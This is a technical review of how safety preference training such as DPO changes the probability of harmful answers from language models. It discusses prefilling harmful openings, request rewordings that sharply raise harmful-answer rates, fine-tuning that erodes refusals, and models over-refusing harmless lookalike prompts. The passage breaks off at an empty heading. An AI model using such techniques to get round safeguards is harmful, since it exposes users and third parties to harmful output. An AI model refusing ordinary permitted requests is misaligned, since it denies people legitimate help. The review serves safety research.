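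The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every harmful answer that p can, but it varies widely if the weights are uneven. If half of p's harmful probability lies in answers that q almost never produces, most runs will miss those answers and give about half the true total. An occasional run will include one with a very large weight and give an estimate that is far too high. The ideal q would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as p. Every weight would then equal the harmful total, so a single sample would be enough, but building such a q would require already knowing that total.

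In tests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same totals as 10,000 direct samples for most requests. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The direct estimates are imprecise when harmful answers are rare. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the importance-sampling estimates, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4, are far too small to check by direct sampling. Rewording a request can change its total by several orders of magnitude.

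### Measuring what training removed and what remains

Angell and colleagues measured the total probability of harmful answers only in trained models, so their results don't show how much training lowered it. Before preference training, the total for Llama-3.1-8B could have been a thousand times higher or nearly the same.

A paired measurement would estimate the total probability of a harmful answer to each request in both the reference model and the trained model, using the same prompt format, temperature and judge. Direct sampling may be enough for the reference model if it still answers harmfully fairly often, but the trained model will probably need importance sampling. The results should include the change in log-odds for each request as well as the average probability before and after training. If the probability falls from 20% to 0.02% for one request and stays at 0.1% for another,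 the average falls by a factor of about 170, even though training did not change the second.

The same data would connect the total to the log-likelihoods of single texts. Write Δ(y) for the change in a response's log-likelihood between the two models. Using the reference model as q in the formula above, and dividing by its own harmful total, gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{harm}}^{\text{trained}}(x)}{P_{\text{harm}}^{\text{ref}}(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}},\; h(y;x)=1}\left[e^{\Delta(y)}\right].$$

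The log of the total probability of a harmful answer can't fall by more than the average drop in log-probability across harmful answers sampled from the reference model, because an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. It can fall by much less if the probabilities of some of these answers hardly change.

In practice, samples from the reference model would miss any harmful answers that it rarely produced and that became more likely during training. Finding them requires sampling from the trained model or a less safe version of it.

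## Does the fall extend to paraphrases and to harmful responses never seen in training?

Rewordings of a rejected response become less likely during DPO even though training never uses them. Unrelated text becomes less likely too, so only part of that fall depends on what the response says. Preference training can also make harmful answers rarer when models are sampled on new prompts, but the remaining risk varies greatly with the user's wording.

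In the flatmate example, the rejected answer advised waiting until she leaves her phone unlocked. Training on that pair could also affect:

- the same advice in other words
- a different harmful answer to the same prompt, such as advice on guessing her passcode
- harmful answers to new prompts, such as a request to track a partner's location in secret.

The published likelihood curves cover only rewordings. Evidence on other harmful answers and new prompts comes from sampling.

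### Rewordings of the rejected response

Ren and Sutherland asked ChatGPT to rewrite each chosen and rejected response twice, once keeping the meaning but changing as many words as possible, and once keeping the format but changing the meaning as much as possible. They then scored the rewrites while training the model on the originals with DPO.

The rejected response lost likelihood fastest, followed by its rewrites, then the rewrites of the chosen response, and finally the chosen response itself, which also became less likely. The order was the same in a Qwen1.5 model and three Pythia models, on both Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The paper gives no final values, but the axis for the rewrites in the main figure runs from about −120 to −220, so their average fall can't have been much more than 100 nats.

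ChatGPT didn't reliably follow the instructions for the two kinds of rewrite, so comparing them can't reliably show whether the effect depends on meaning or form. In the example that Ren and Sutherland print, the rejected response offers to help further if the user describes the situation. The rewrite that should have changed the meaning makes the same offer in similar words.

ChatGPT's style is another complication. Ren and Sutherland measured how SFT on one response affected others and found that the network treated all ChatGPT-written responses as very similar, regardless of meaning. But ChatGPT wrote the rewrites of both chosen and rejected responses, so shared style can't explain why the likelihood of the rejected rewrites fell faster. That gap is better evidence that the fall depends on the particular response.

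Differences in length could also contribute to the gap, but an SFT result suggests they are unlikely to explain all of it. During ordinary SFT on the chosen responses, rewrites of those responses lost likelihood more slowly than the model's own original answers, while rewrites of the rejected responses did not. When Ren and Sutherland trained a Pythia model on the rejected responses instead, the pattern reversed. The rewrites were the same in both runs, so the difference came from which response the model was learning.

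### Why training on one text changes another

The gradient of a text's log-likelihood measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the log-likelihood. If two texts have similar gradients, a change to the weights that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity with inner products of gradients. It explains why a network trained on handwritten digits gives some probability to 9 when shown a 4. The two digits look alike, so training on one affects the other.

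For a small DPO step, the change in any text z is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(z \mid x) \approx \eta s\,\big(\langle v_z, v_w\rangle - \langle v_z, v_l\rangle\big),$$

where η is the learning rate, s is the strength of the DPO push, and v_z, v_w and v_l are the gradients for z, the chosen response and the rejected one. A text loses likelihood if its gradient overlaps more with the rejected response's gradient than with the chosen one's. Some invented values show what this can mean for a safety pair.

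| Text | Overlap with chosen | Overlap with rejected | Change per unit of ηs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected harmful answer | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| The same answer reworded | 1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| A different harmful answer | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| A harmless answer in the same style | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| The refusal reworded | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The likelihoods of the different harmful answer and the harmless answer fall equally here. Gradient similarity depends on style, format and topic as well as harmfulness, so a fall in the likelihood of similar texts doesn't show that the network has learned to avoid harm.

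Computing the full kernel for a language model takes too much memory and computation, because it requires a gradient for every possible token at each position, and each gradient has an entry for every weight. Ren and Sutherland instead used observed changes in the predictions to calculate a lower bound on the kernel's size. The relative influence of different texts stayed fairly stable during training, as their analysis assumes.

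Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the effect of similarity by taking one DPO step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it wasn't in the data.

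Their theory doesn't predict that gain. It assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, so a response that never appears in the data gets no update. They also prove that a model can minimize the DPO loss regardless of how it distributes probability among the unseen responses. If unseen harmful responses become rarer, it is because the network processes them like the rejected ones.

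### Subtracting the general fall

The likelihood of unrelated text hardly changes after one training step on one pair, but it falls a lot over a full DPO run. In his thesis, Ren attributes this to the combined effect of thousands of rejected responses, each of which lowers the likelihood of unrelated text slightly. Chosen responses raise likelihood, but mostly for text similar to them.

Ren illustrates the difference with a toy model that predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 16. Training it only to raise the likelihood of random sequences made its predictions flatter. When training also lowered the likelihood of other random sequences of the same length, the predictions became more peaked, so the effects of raising and lowering likelihoods didn't cancel out.

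A researcher can estimate how much of a paraphrase's fall in log-likelihood is specific to it by subtracting the fall in unrelated text of the same length. For example, if a 40-token paraphrase of a harmful answer falls by 30 nats and an unrelated 40-token text falls by 24, only 6 nats are specific to the paraphrase. If the unrelated text instead had 80 tokens and fell by 48 nats, comparing the totals would wrongly suggest that training had affected the paraphrase less than the unrelated text.

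The control should also start out about as likely as the paraphrase. Scrambling the words of a chosen response keeps its length, but in Ren and Sutherland's plots for Anthropic-HH it lowers the starting log-likelihood by more than 200 nats. Squeezing tends to reduce the probability of already unlikely outputs by a larger proportion, so scrambled text would probably exaggerate the general fall. Fluent answers to other questions are a better control.

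Comparing the paraphrase with an unrelated text, even a well-matched one, can't show whether the paraphrase became less likely because of its topic or its harmfulness. A further control for the flatmate prompt could be a harmless explanation of how phone locks work, in the same style as the rejected answer. If the explanation's likelihood falls as much as the paraphrase's, training has made the model less likely to discuss phones in general, not just to give advice on spying.

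Only some of these comparisons exist. Ren and Sutherland plot the likelihoods of rewrites and unrelated text but don't calculate the difference. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, the likelihood of the original rejected responses fell slightly less than that of unrelated text, so there was no fall specific to rejected responses that could extend to paraphrases, unless differences in length hid one.

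Machine unlearning raises the same problem because it tries to remove particular information from a model. Paraphrases are a natural test of whether the model has lost the information or only one way of stating it. One unlearning method, negative preference optimization, uses a loss like DPO's without the chosen response. But the information need not be harmful, and the model doesn't have to learn to refuse, so unlearning results are only indirect evidence about safety training.

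The control for unrelated text matters at least as much in unlearning. Ren warns that reversing the sign of the learning rate, as many unlearning methods in effect do, often has undesirable effects in language models. These methods have no chosen response to provide the upward push that offsets the squeeze at the first token in DPO. A large fall in the likelihood of paraphrases of the target text could therefore be part of a general decline, and a study would need to show that the likelihood of comparable text on other subjects fell by less.

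### Harmful answers to new prompts

Sampling responses from the model separates a drop in harmful answers from the general fall in likelihood. If harmful and harmless answers all lost the same number of nats, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one would leave the harmful share unchanged. A lower rate of harmful answers therefore means that harmful answers as a whole, across all wordings, lost probability relative to other answers.

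Several of the harmful-answer rates already reported, including those for DPO on StrongREJECT and SafeDPO on XSTest, were measured on prompts outside the training data. The damage can generalize too, since the refusal rate on held-out prompts was lower in the SORRY-Bench experiment.

These tests use new requests, but many of the kinds of harm were probably covered in training. They also use only one wording per request, or a few jailbreaks, and a model with a low rate of harmful responses to those wordings can still have a high rate on others.

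Angell and colleagues measured how much rewording a request changes the probability that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer. They had Grok-3 reword each of 309 StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways, without attempting a jailbreak, and estimated the total probability of a harmful answer to each version with their importance-sampling method. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but some changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their results for two requests. The last column is calculated from the published probabilities.

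| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^−12 | 0.0015 | +19.5 |
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 0.0014 | +9.2 |
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | – |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 0.19 | +12.4 |
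| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 0.28 | +14.9 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^−4 | 0.45 | +8.3 |

Phi-4 would answer the original xenophobia question harmfully about once in a million attempts, and its worst rewording about once in five. That difference is larger than the 1 to 6 nats by which preference training lowered the log-likelihood of harmful responses in most of the measured runs.

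The comparison exaggerates the effect of rewording because each row shows only the worst of 25 versions, and choosing the highest estimate also favours those that are too high by chance. The very small probabilities are uncertain too. But the large ones are easy to check, and when Angell and colleagues sampled responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates, they needed fewer samples to get harmful answers.

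Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with a split they describe as random. If they assigned rewordings individually, almost every request would have had versions in both groups, so the test would show that they can forecast the risk of new wordings of known requests. Forecasting the risk of new requests could be harder.

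None of this shows how safety training changed the models' sensitivity to wording. The pretrained models may have varied just as much, or training may have lowered the risk on common wordings and missed unusual ones. Estimating the probability of a harmful response to each of the 25 rewordings before and after training would distinguish these possibilities. If the average log-odds fell by 6 nats but the log-odds for the riskiest wording didn't change, training would offer little protection against a user who tried several versions.

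### When refusal spreads to harmless prompts

A model can refuse new harmful prompts because they resemble ones it was trained to refuse, but it can also refuse harmless prompts for the same reason. For example, a model trained to refuse violent requests may refuse to help a programmer kill a Python process because the wording is similar.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in SFT rather than preference optimization. The researchers trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models learned to refuse more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. By the end of training, they refused more than 20% of these harmless prompts. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes rose to about 10% before its responses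 showed any sign of refusal.

That probability is a sum over a fixed list of refusal phrases. Some phrases begin with shorter ones on the list, so the sum may count some refusals twice. The sum is better for following the trend than for estimating an exact refusal rate.

Lu and colleagues traced the spread to gradient similarity at the first token of the answer. Harmful prompts and their lookalikes had highly similar gradients, and the similarity stayed fairly stable throughout training, so SFT on refusals kept raising the refusal probability for both.

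Before teaching refusals, they then added a training stage to push apart the network's internal representations of harmful prompts and lookalikes, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 lookalikes from XSTest. For comparison, they added lookalikes with helpful answers to the ordinary SFT data. The rates below come from OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 lookalikes, and from five benchmarks of harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | Lookalikes answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
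|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusal SFT | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusal SFT with lookalikes | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Separation, then refusal SFT | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal SFT | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal SFT with lookalikes | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separation, then refusal SFT | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal SFT | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal SFT with lookalikes | 59% | 91% |
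| Llama-3-8B | Separation, then refusal SFT | 85% | 91% |

The extra stage lowered the gradient similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes, and the models then answered many more lookalikes while staying about as safe. This supports similarity as the cause more strongly than a correlation would, although the extra stage may have changed the models in other useful ways. But for the two larger models, a model judge preferred the resulting answers to those of ordinary refusal SFT in only about 46% of comparisons.

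Preference optimization can also make a model refuse harmless prompts more often, but it doesn't always. After DPO in Guan and colleagues' experiments, the small Qwen model refused harmless prompts much more often, while Llama-3.1-8B refused them slightly less often. A drop in harmful answers alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has become better at recognizing harmful requests or refuses anything that resembles them.

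## Is harmful text made less likely throughout, or is probability only moved to refusals?

Safety training makes models much less likely to begin a harmful answer, but often does less to stop them continuing one. Released chat models differ most from their base models in the first few tokens of a response. When researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model produced a harmful continuation about half the time. DPO can lower the likelihood of harmful text far into a response, but models trained this way still continued many harmful openings. There is little sign that preference training removes the ability to write harmful text.

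### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The rejected answer in the flatmate example begins "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked on the table, then". If training makes this answer rarer, it could have changed the model in three ways:

- Reweighting moves probability from harmful answers to refusals. The model rarely begins with "Wait", but if someone supplies the first eleven words, it completes the advice as readily as before.
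- Suppression lowers the probability of harmful text throughout the answer. Given the same eleven words, the model is more likely than before to break off or change course.
- Removal takes away the ability itself. The model no longer knows the trick and can't describe it in any context.

To compare these predictions, score a fixed harmful answer h by teacher forcing and record the change at each token:

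$$\delta_t = \log \pi(h_t \mid x, h_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(h_t \mid x, h_{<t}).$$

The sum of these changes is the change in the whole answer's log-likelihood. The hypotheses differ in where the falls should occur.

| | Opening tokens | Later tokens | After someone supplies a harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | fall sharply | about unchanged | harmful about as often as before |
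| Suppression | fall | fall | harmful less often |
| Removal | may not change | informative tokens fall to the level of a guess | fluent, but without the information |

Removing knowledge from a model can lower the probability of a correct answer only to about chance. Suppose an answer says which of two ways to turn a tool, and the model gave the right word a probability of 95%. If training removed all information about the direction, that probability would fall to about 50%, a loss of only 0.6 nats. If it fell to 1%, the model would still have to contain some information about the right direction in order to favor the wrong one so strongly.

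### The same nine nats in two places

Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of a 200-token harmful answer by 9 nats, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely. The whole drop could occur at the first token, or it could be spread evenly, at 0.045 nats per token. If it all occurs at the first token, then once that token is supplied, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training. If the drop is spread evenly, the rest is still about 7,700 times less likely.

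| Tokens already supplied | Fall in the rest, if all 9 nats are at the first token | Fall in the rest, if each token loses 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 nats | 9 nats |
| 1 | 0 | 8.96 nats |
| 20 | 0 | 8.1 nats |
| 100 | 0 | 4.5 nats |

Given the first twenty tokens of this answer, the first model is exactly as likely to write the rest as it was before training, while the second is about 3,300 times less likely to do so.

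The second model isn't necessarily safer. A loss of 0.045 nats lowers a token's probability by 4.4%. If the lost probability goes to a refusal at every step, the chance of getting through the remaining 180 tokens without refusing is about 0.03%, but if it goes to synonyms, the model gives the same advice in other words. Interpreting the profile of one text therefore also requires samples of what the model writes after the opening.

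### What the RLHF optimum predicts at each token

The optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective multiplies the reference model's probability of all equally bad answers by the same factor. The effect on each token's probability depends on how often the reference model would abandon a harmful answer after starting it.

Let q be the probability that the reference model, continuing from the text so far, ends up with a harmful answer. Let G be the reward gap between a refusal and a harmful answer, divided by β. Adding up the reweighted probabilities of all possible continuations gives

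$$\delta_t = \log \frac{V(q_t)}{V(q_{t-1})}, \qquad V(q) = q + (1-q)\,e^{G}.$$

A token loses more probability the more it raises the chance of a harmful ending. In the earlier example, the reference model answered harmfully 30% of the time and G was 10, so each harmful answer lost 9.6 nats. The table divides that loss between the first token and the rest.

| Reference model's chance of ending harmfully after the first token | Fall at the first token | Fall at later tokens | Trained model's chance of ending harmfully after the first token |
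|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6 nats | 0 | 100% |
| 99.99% | 8.5 nats | 1.2 nats | 31% |
| 99% | 4.2 nats | 5.4 nats | 0.4% |

If the reference model recovers from a harmful opening only once in a hundred times, the trained model at the optimum almost always recovers. The objective therefore favours a first-token fix only if the reference model practically never recovers. A real model that changes only its first few tokens may not have reached the optimum.

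The formula also predicts that two equally bad answers lose the same total number of nats, whatever their lengths. Measured DPO runs don't fit this prediction. Ren and Sutherland found that rejected responses lost likelihood faster than ChatGPT's rewordings of them, and differences in length can't reconcile that result with the formula.

Differences in quality could explain the result, since nobody checked that each rewording was as bad as the original. The runs also used general preference data and stopped well short of any optimum. Still, exact reweighting is a poor description of what DPO did to those texts. This doesn't establish that DPO suppresses harmful content, since a network can lower the probability of one memorized wording from start to finish without making similar advice less likely.

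### Where chat models differ from their base models

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. They fed these answers to both versions of each model and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at every position.

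The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Two sampling experiments fit this pattern. In the first, Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by making a refusal's first words more likely.

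In the second experiment, the researchers prefilled the model's response with the opening of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers without prefilling, but it answered harmfully 42.1% of the time with five harmful tokens prefilled and 57.0% of the time with forty.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that the divergence in Llama-3.1-8B also fell, from about 1.8 nats at the start of the response to about 0.5 nats by around the twentieth token.

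A low divergence at later positions is weaker evidence for reweighting than it seems, because KL divergence compares all possible next tokens and doesn't single out the harmful one. With a divergence of 0.5 nats, a token that had a probability of 50% could stay there or fall to 4.8%, a loss of 2.3 nats. A loss of that size at each of 100 tokens would add up to 230 nats. A high divergence can also come from a change of style. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, most were line breaks, punctuation and common words. The prefilling results don't have this problem, because they are based on counts of harmful answers.

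The studies explain the concentration on early tokens differently. Bach and colleagues attribute it to next-token training in general, where early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence everything that follows. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training data. People who write SFT examples don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would write afterwards.

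The second explanation predicts that training on complete harmful texts, as DPO on off-policy pairs does, should reach deeper.

### Harmful text scored token by token

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measures how log-likelihood changes at each position of harmful answers, which most studies do not. The researchers used versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the refusals. They trained these models with DPO on about 7,400 pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, then scored 200 unsafe responses from held-out pairs, up to position 128.

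Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of each token between positions 20 and 100 by 3.3 on average. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but if they are natural, as is usual, the total drop over these positions alone was more than 260 nats. GPT-4o-mini classified the scored responses as harmful, and they were absent from the training data, so the result is clear evidence that DPO can change more than the opening of a response.

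A second version of the training sorted the pairs from easy to hard and split them into three stages, with the model from each stage serving as the reference for the next. The average fall per token between positions 20 and 100 increased to 9.0. The total fall also grew about threefold, so the curriculum seems to have strengthened the fall at all positions more than it shifted the fall towards later tokens, although the paper calls the result deeper alignment. Resetting the reference returns the margin to zero and restores the full strength of DPO's push, which may be enough to explain the difference.

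Falls of this size evidently don't apply to every harmful wording, since they would make a harmful continuation practically impossible. A prefilling test gave the same models the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer to each of 400 prompts. The table converts the published harmful rates into changes in log-odds from the untrained starting model, using the average rate over three benchmarks for direct requests.

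| Model | Training | Direct requests | After 20 harmful tokens | Harmful rate after 20 harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | standard DPO | −3.7 | −2.4 | 88.2% → 41.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | staged curriculum | −4.3 | −2.9 | 88.2% → 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | standard DPO | −2.5 | −1.7 | 88.8% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | staged curriculum | −3.9 | −3.3 | 88.8% → 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | standard DPO | −3.2 | −2.2 | 82.0% → 34.2% |
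| Yi-1.5-9B | staged curriculum | −4.7 | −3.2 | 82.0% → 15.3% |

After a harmful opening, standard DPO still lowered the log-odds by about two thirds as much as it did for direct requests. Pure reweighting would have left the rates in the last column unchanged. A loss of 3.3 nats on each of 80 tokens makes a particular text about e^264 times less likely, but the harmful rate fell by only about a third to three fifths, so much of the lost probability must have gone to other harmful continuations.

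The judge read the supplied opening together with the continuation, so it may have flagged some answers in which the model went on to refuse. All 200 scored texts were harmful, so it is unclear how much of the 3.3-nat fall in likelihood reflects the general fall that DPO also causes in unrelated text. The models did keep most of their general knowledge and refused almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts, so they hadn't simply collapsed.

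### Teaching a model to turn back

If models stay harmful after a harmful opening because training never covers that situation, the obvious remedy is to train on it. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which the start of a harmful answer is followed by a refusal. The harmful part was empty in half of the cases and 1 to 100 tokens long in the rest. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and, to preserve its other behaviour, on its own answers to harmless instructions.

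| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The log-odds fell by 3.2 to 3.6 nats at every depth, and the divergence from the base model rose over the later tokens. The model's win rate on a general instruction-following test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. In a separate test of the same remedy on the same chat model, Bach and colleagues found that the rate of harmful responses after a prefilled opening fell from 23.0% to 0.8%.

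This remedy uses SFT and lowers the probability of harmful tokens only indirectly, by making a refusal likely after each one. If the refusal gets 90% of the probability at some position, every harmful continuation there loses 2.3 nats of log-probability, and their probabilities relative to each other stay the same. This counts as suppression by the definitions above, because harmful text becomes less likely after it has begun. It still works by moving probability to refusals, but at many positions instead of one.

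Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, add the missing training pressure to make harmful text less likely. One half of their loss trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening of random length. Unlike in DPO, the push towards the refusal doesn't fade as the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, so the model can still learn to refuse when the harmful answer is already very unlikely. The other half is an unlearning loss called negative preference optimization. They describe this half as unlearning harmful knowledge, but it directly trains the model only to make the harmful texts in the training data less likely.

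### Models that decide later

Safety training can change a model most at a point after its first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and state a decision before it replies. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision token, and the difference then faded over the reply. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either more or less safe. This fits the formula for the RLHF optimum, in which probability falls at the tokens that settle the outcome. In an ordinary chat model the outcome tends to be settled in the first few words, but in this model it is settled at the decision token.

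*SAVeR²* (2026) reports that divergence from the base model was spread more evenly across the responses of a reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards. On safety data, the divergence stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stayed low. The model's reasoning about harmful requests evidently differs from the base model's throughout. Like the other KL measurements, this one doesn't measure how much probability any harmful answer lost.

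### What changes inside the network

If training removed an ability, the removal should leave some trace in the weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such a trace in GPT-2 Medium, using toxic language as the unwanted behaviour.

Each layer of such a network includes several thousand neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the input determines how strongly the neuron adds that vector to the running computation. Some of these vectors raise the probability of recognizable groups of words. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the network's internal state, then selected the 128 output vectors most similar to the direction the classifier had learned. Several of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

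They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed, and every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the input to the toxic neurons had changed, so they activated less. In three printed examples, the swear word that had been the most likely next token was still among the top five after DPO.

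Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. They could bring the toxic behaviour back by reactivating the vectors, which is better evidence that the ability remains than small changes in weights. Small changes would prove little alone, because a short training run at a low learning rate hardly moves any weight.

Their account of how the bypass works was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models and tested how much of DPO's effect comes from changes in the toxic neurons. They set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO, changing nothing else. If DPO worked only by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, this should have reproduced its entire effect.

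| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share of the fall from 256 toxic neurons | Share from four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the fall. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network, including increased activity in neurons whose output points away from toxicity. The last column, calculated from the published scores, covers four groups of neurons that together reproduced most of DPO's effect or exceeded it.

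That match should follow almost automatically from how the four groups were chosen. They contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity, slightly more than half of all neurons, and exclude every neuron whose contribution moved towards it. The low share of the toxic neurons is more informative. It makes the change harder to locate, but it does not make removal more likely. Yang and colleagues also found the output vectors nearly unchanged in all four models.

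Unlike the usual safety training pairs, the toxicity pairs contained no refusals, so the models learned to continue the sentence with other words. DPO can therefore reduce unwanted text without moving probability to refusals.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the network's internal state at that point. From this state, a simple classifier could tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and it separated them better as the response got longer. The signal was much weaker at the last ordinary token. A model can therefore carry information that its answer is harmful while still writing it. This is consistent with reweighting, since the model may have learned to act on such information only at the start of its turn.

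### The best case for each hypothesis, and what would decide

In released chat models, the evidence best supports reweighting, in which probability is only moved to refusals. Starting a base model's response with a few words of apology made it nearly as safe as its chat version, and starting the chat version's response with a few words of compliance undid much of its safety. Given these results, the small changes later in the response look like a side effect of general chat training.

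The best evidence that harmful text becomes less likely throughout is the DPO run on stripped models. Held-out harmful text lost probability at every depth, and harmful continuations became rarer even after a 20-token opening. The chat models may differ because of the training method, since DPO trains on whole harmful answers and on-policy RLHF rarely encounters them. The difference may also come from the measure, since Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models by KL divergence, while the DPO study tracked the change in each harmful token's log-likelihood.

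The measured falls in likelihood are too large to be explained by a loss of knowledge. GPT-2 Medium, which has very little knowledge, predicts Wikipedia text with an average loss of about 3.1 nats per token. A model whose loss on fluent harmful text rises by 9 nats per token is predicting that text far worse than a model without the knowledge would. Guan and colleagues also found that some of DPO's safety disappears after harmless fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if the ability to write harmful text were gone. The case that the ability is removed rests mainly on a gap in the evidence, because the studies of network internals concern swearing, and a model could lose harmful instructions while keeping its vocabulary.

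One experiment could separate the three hypotheses. It would take a model before and after preference training, a set of harmful answers that people have checked, and harmless answers of similar length and style, and it would record:

- the log-likelihood of every token in both sets, to separate a fall specific to harmful text from a general one
- the probability of a refusal at each position, and the harmful token's share of what remains, to show whether probability went to refusals or to other continuations
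- the harmful rate after 0, 5, 20 and 100 supplied tokens, for both versions of the model
- the model's answers when a harmless question calls for the same facts.

If preference optimization only reweighted responses, the harmful rates of the two versions would converge once the opening was in place. If it suppressed harmful text, the rates would stay apart at every depth, but the model would still use the facts to answer harmless questions. It would get those questions wrong only if the facts had been removed.

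## Do harmful responses regain probability under later fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data often makes it answer more harmful requests. In a 2026 comparison of three DPO-trained models, the average rate of harmful answers under one jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6% after the models were fine-tuned for a single pass on ordinary instructions. Researchers have measured this increase in sampled answers, but apparently not in the log-likelihoods of the rejected responses from preference training.

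### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Training on harmless examples affects refusals through gradient similarity, which is also how DPO affects texts outside its training data. If the gradient of a harmless answer's log-likelihood has a negative dot product with that of a refusal, training on the answer makes the refusal less likely. Instruction datasets consist almost entirely of answers that comply immediately, so most examples train the model to start by helping, and this partly generalizes to harmful prompts.

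Safety training can change a model's weights very little, as Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, so another short training run can be enough to cancel the change. In chat models, much of the difference between refusing and complying also lies in the first few tokens, so harmful responses can become likely again if fine-tuning changes little more than how the response begins.

How visible a given shift is depends on the starting rate.

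| Rise in log-odds | Harmful rate, starting from 1% | Harmful rate, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 4 nats | 36% | 0.5% |
| 6 nats | 80% | 3.9% |

A test of 300 requests can barely distinguish the two starting points, since one model would give about three harmful answers and the other probably none. After a shift of 4 nats, the first model is plainly unsafe, while the second still looks safe.

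### The first measurements

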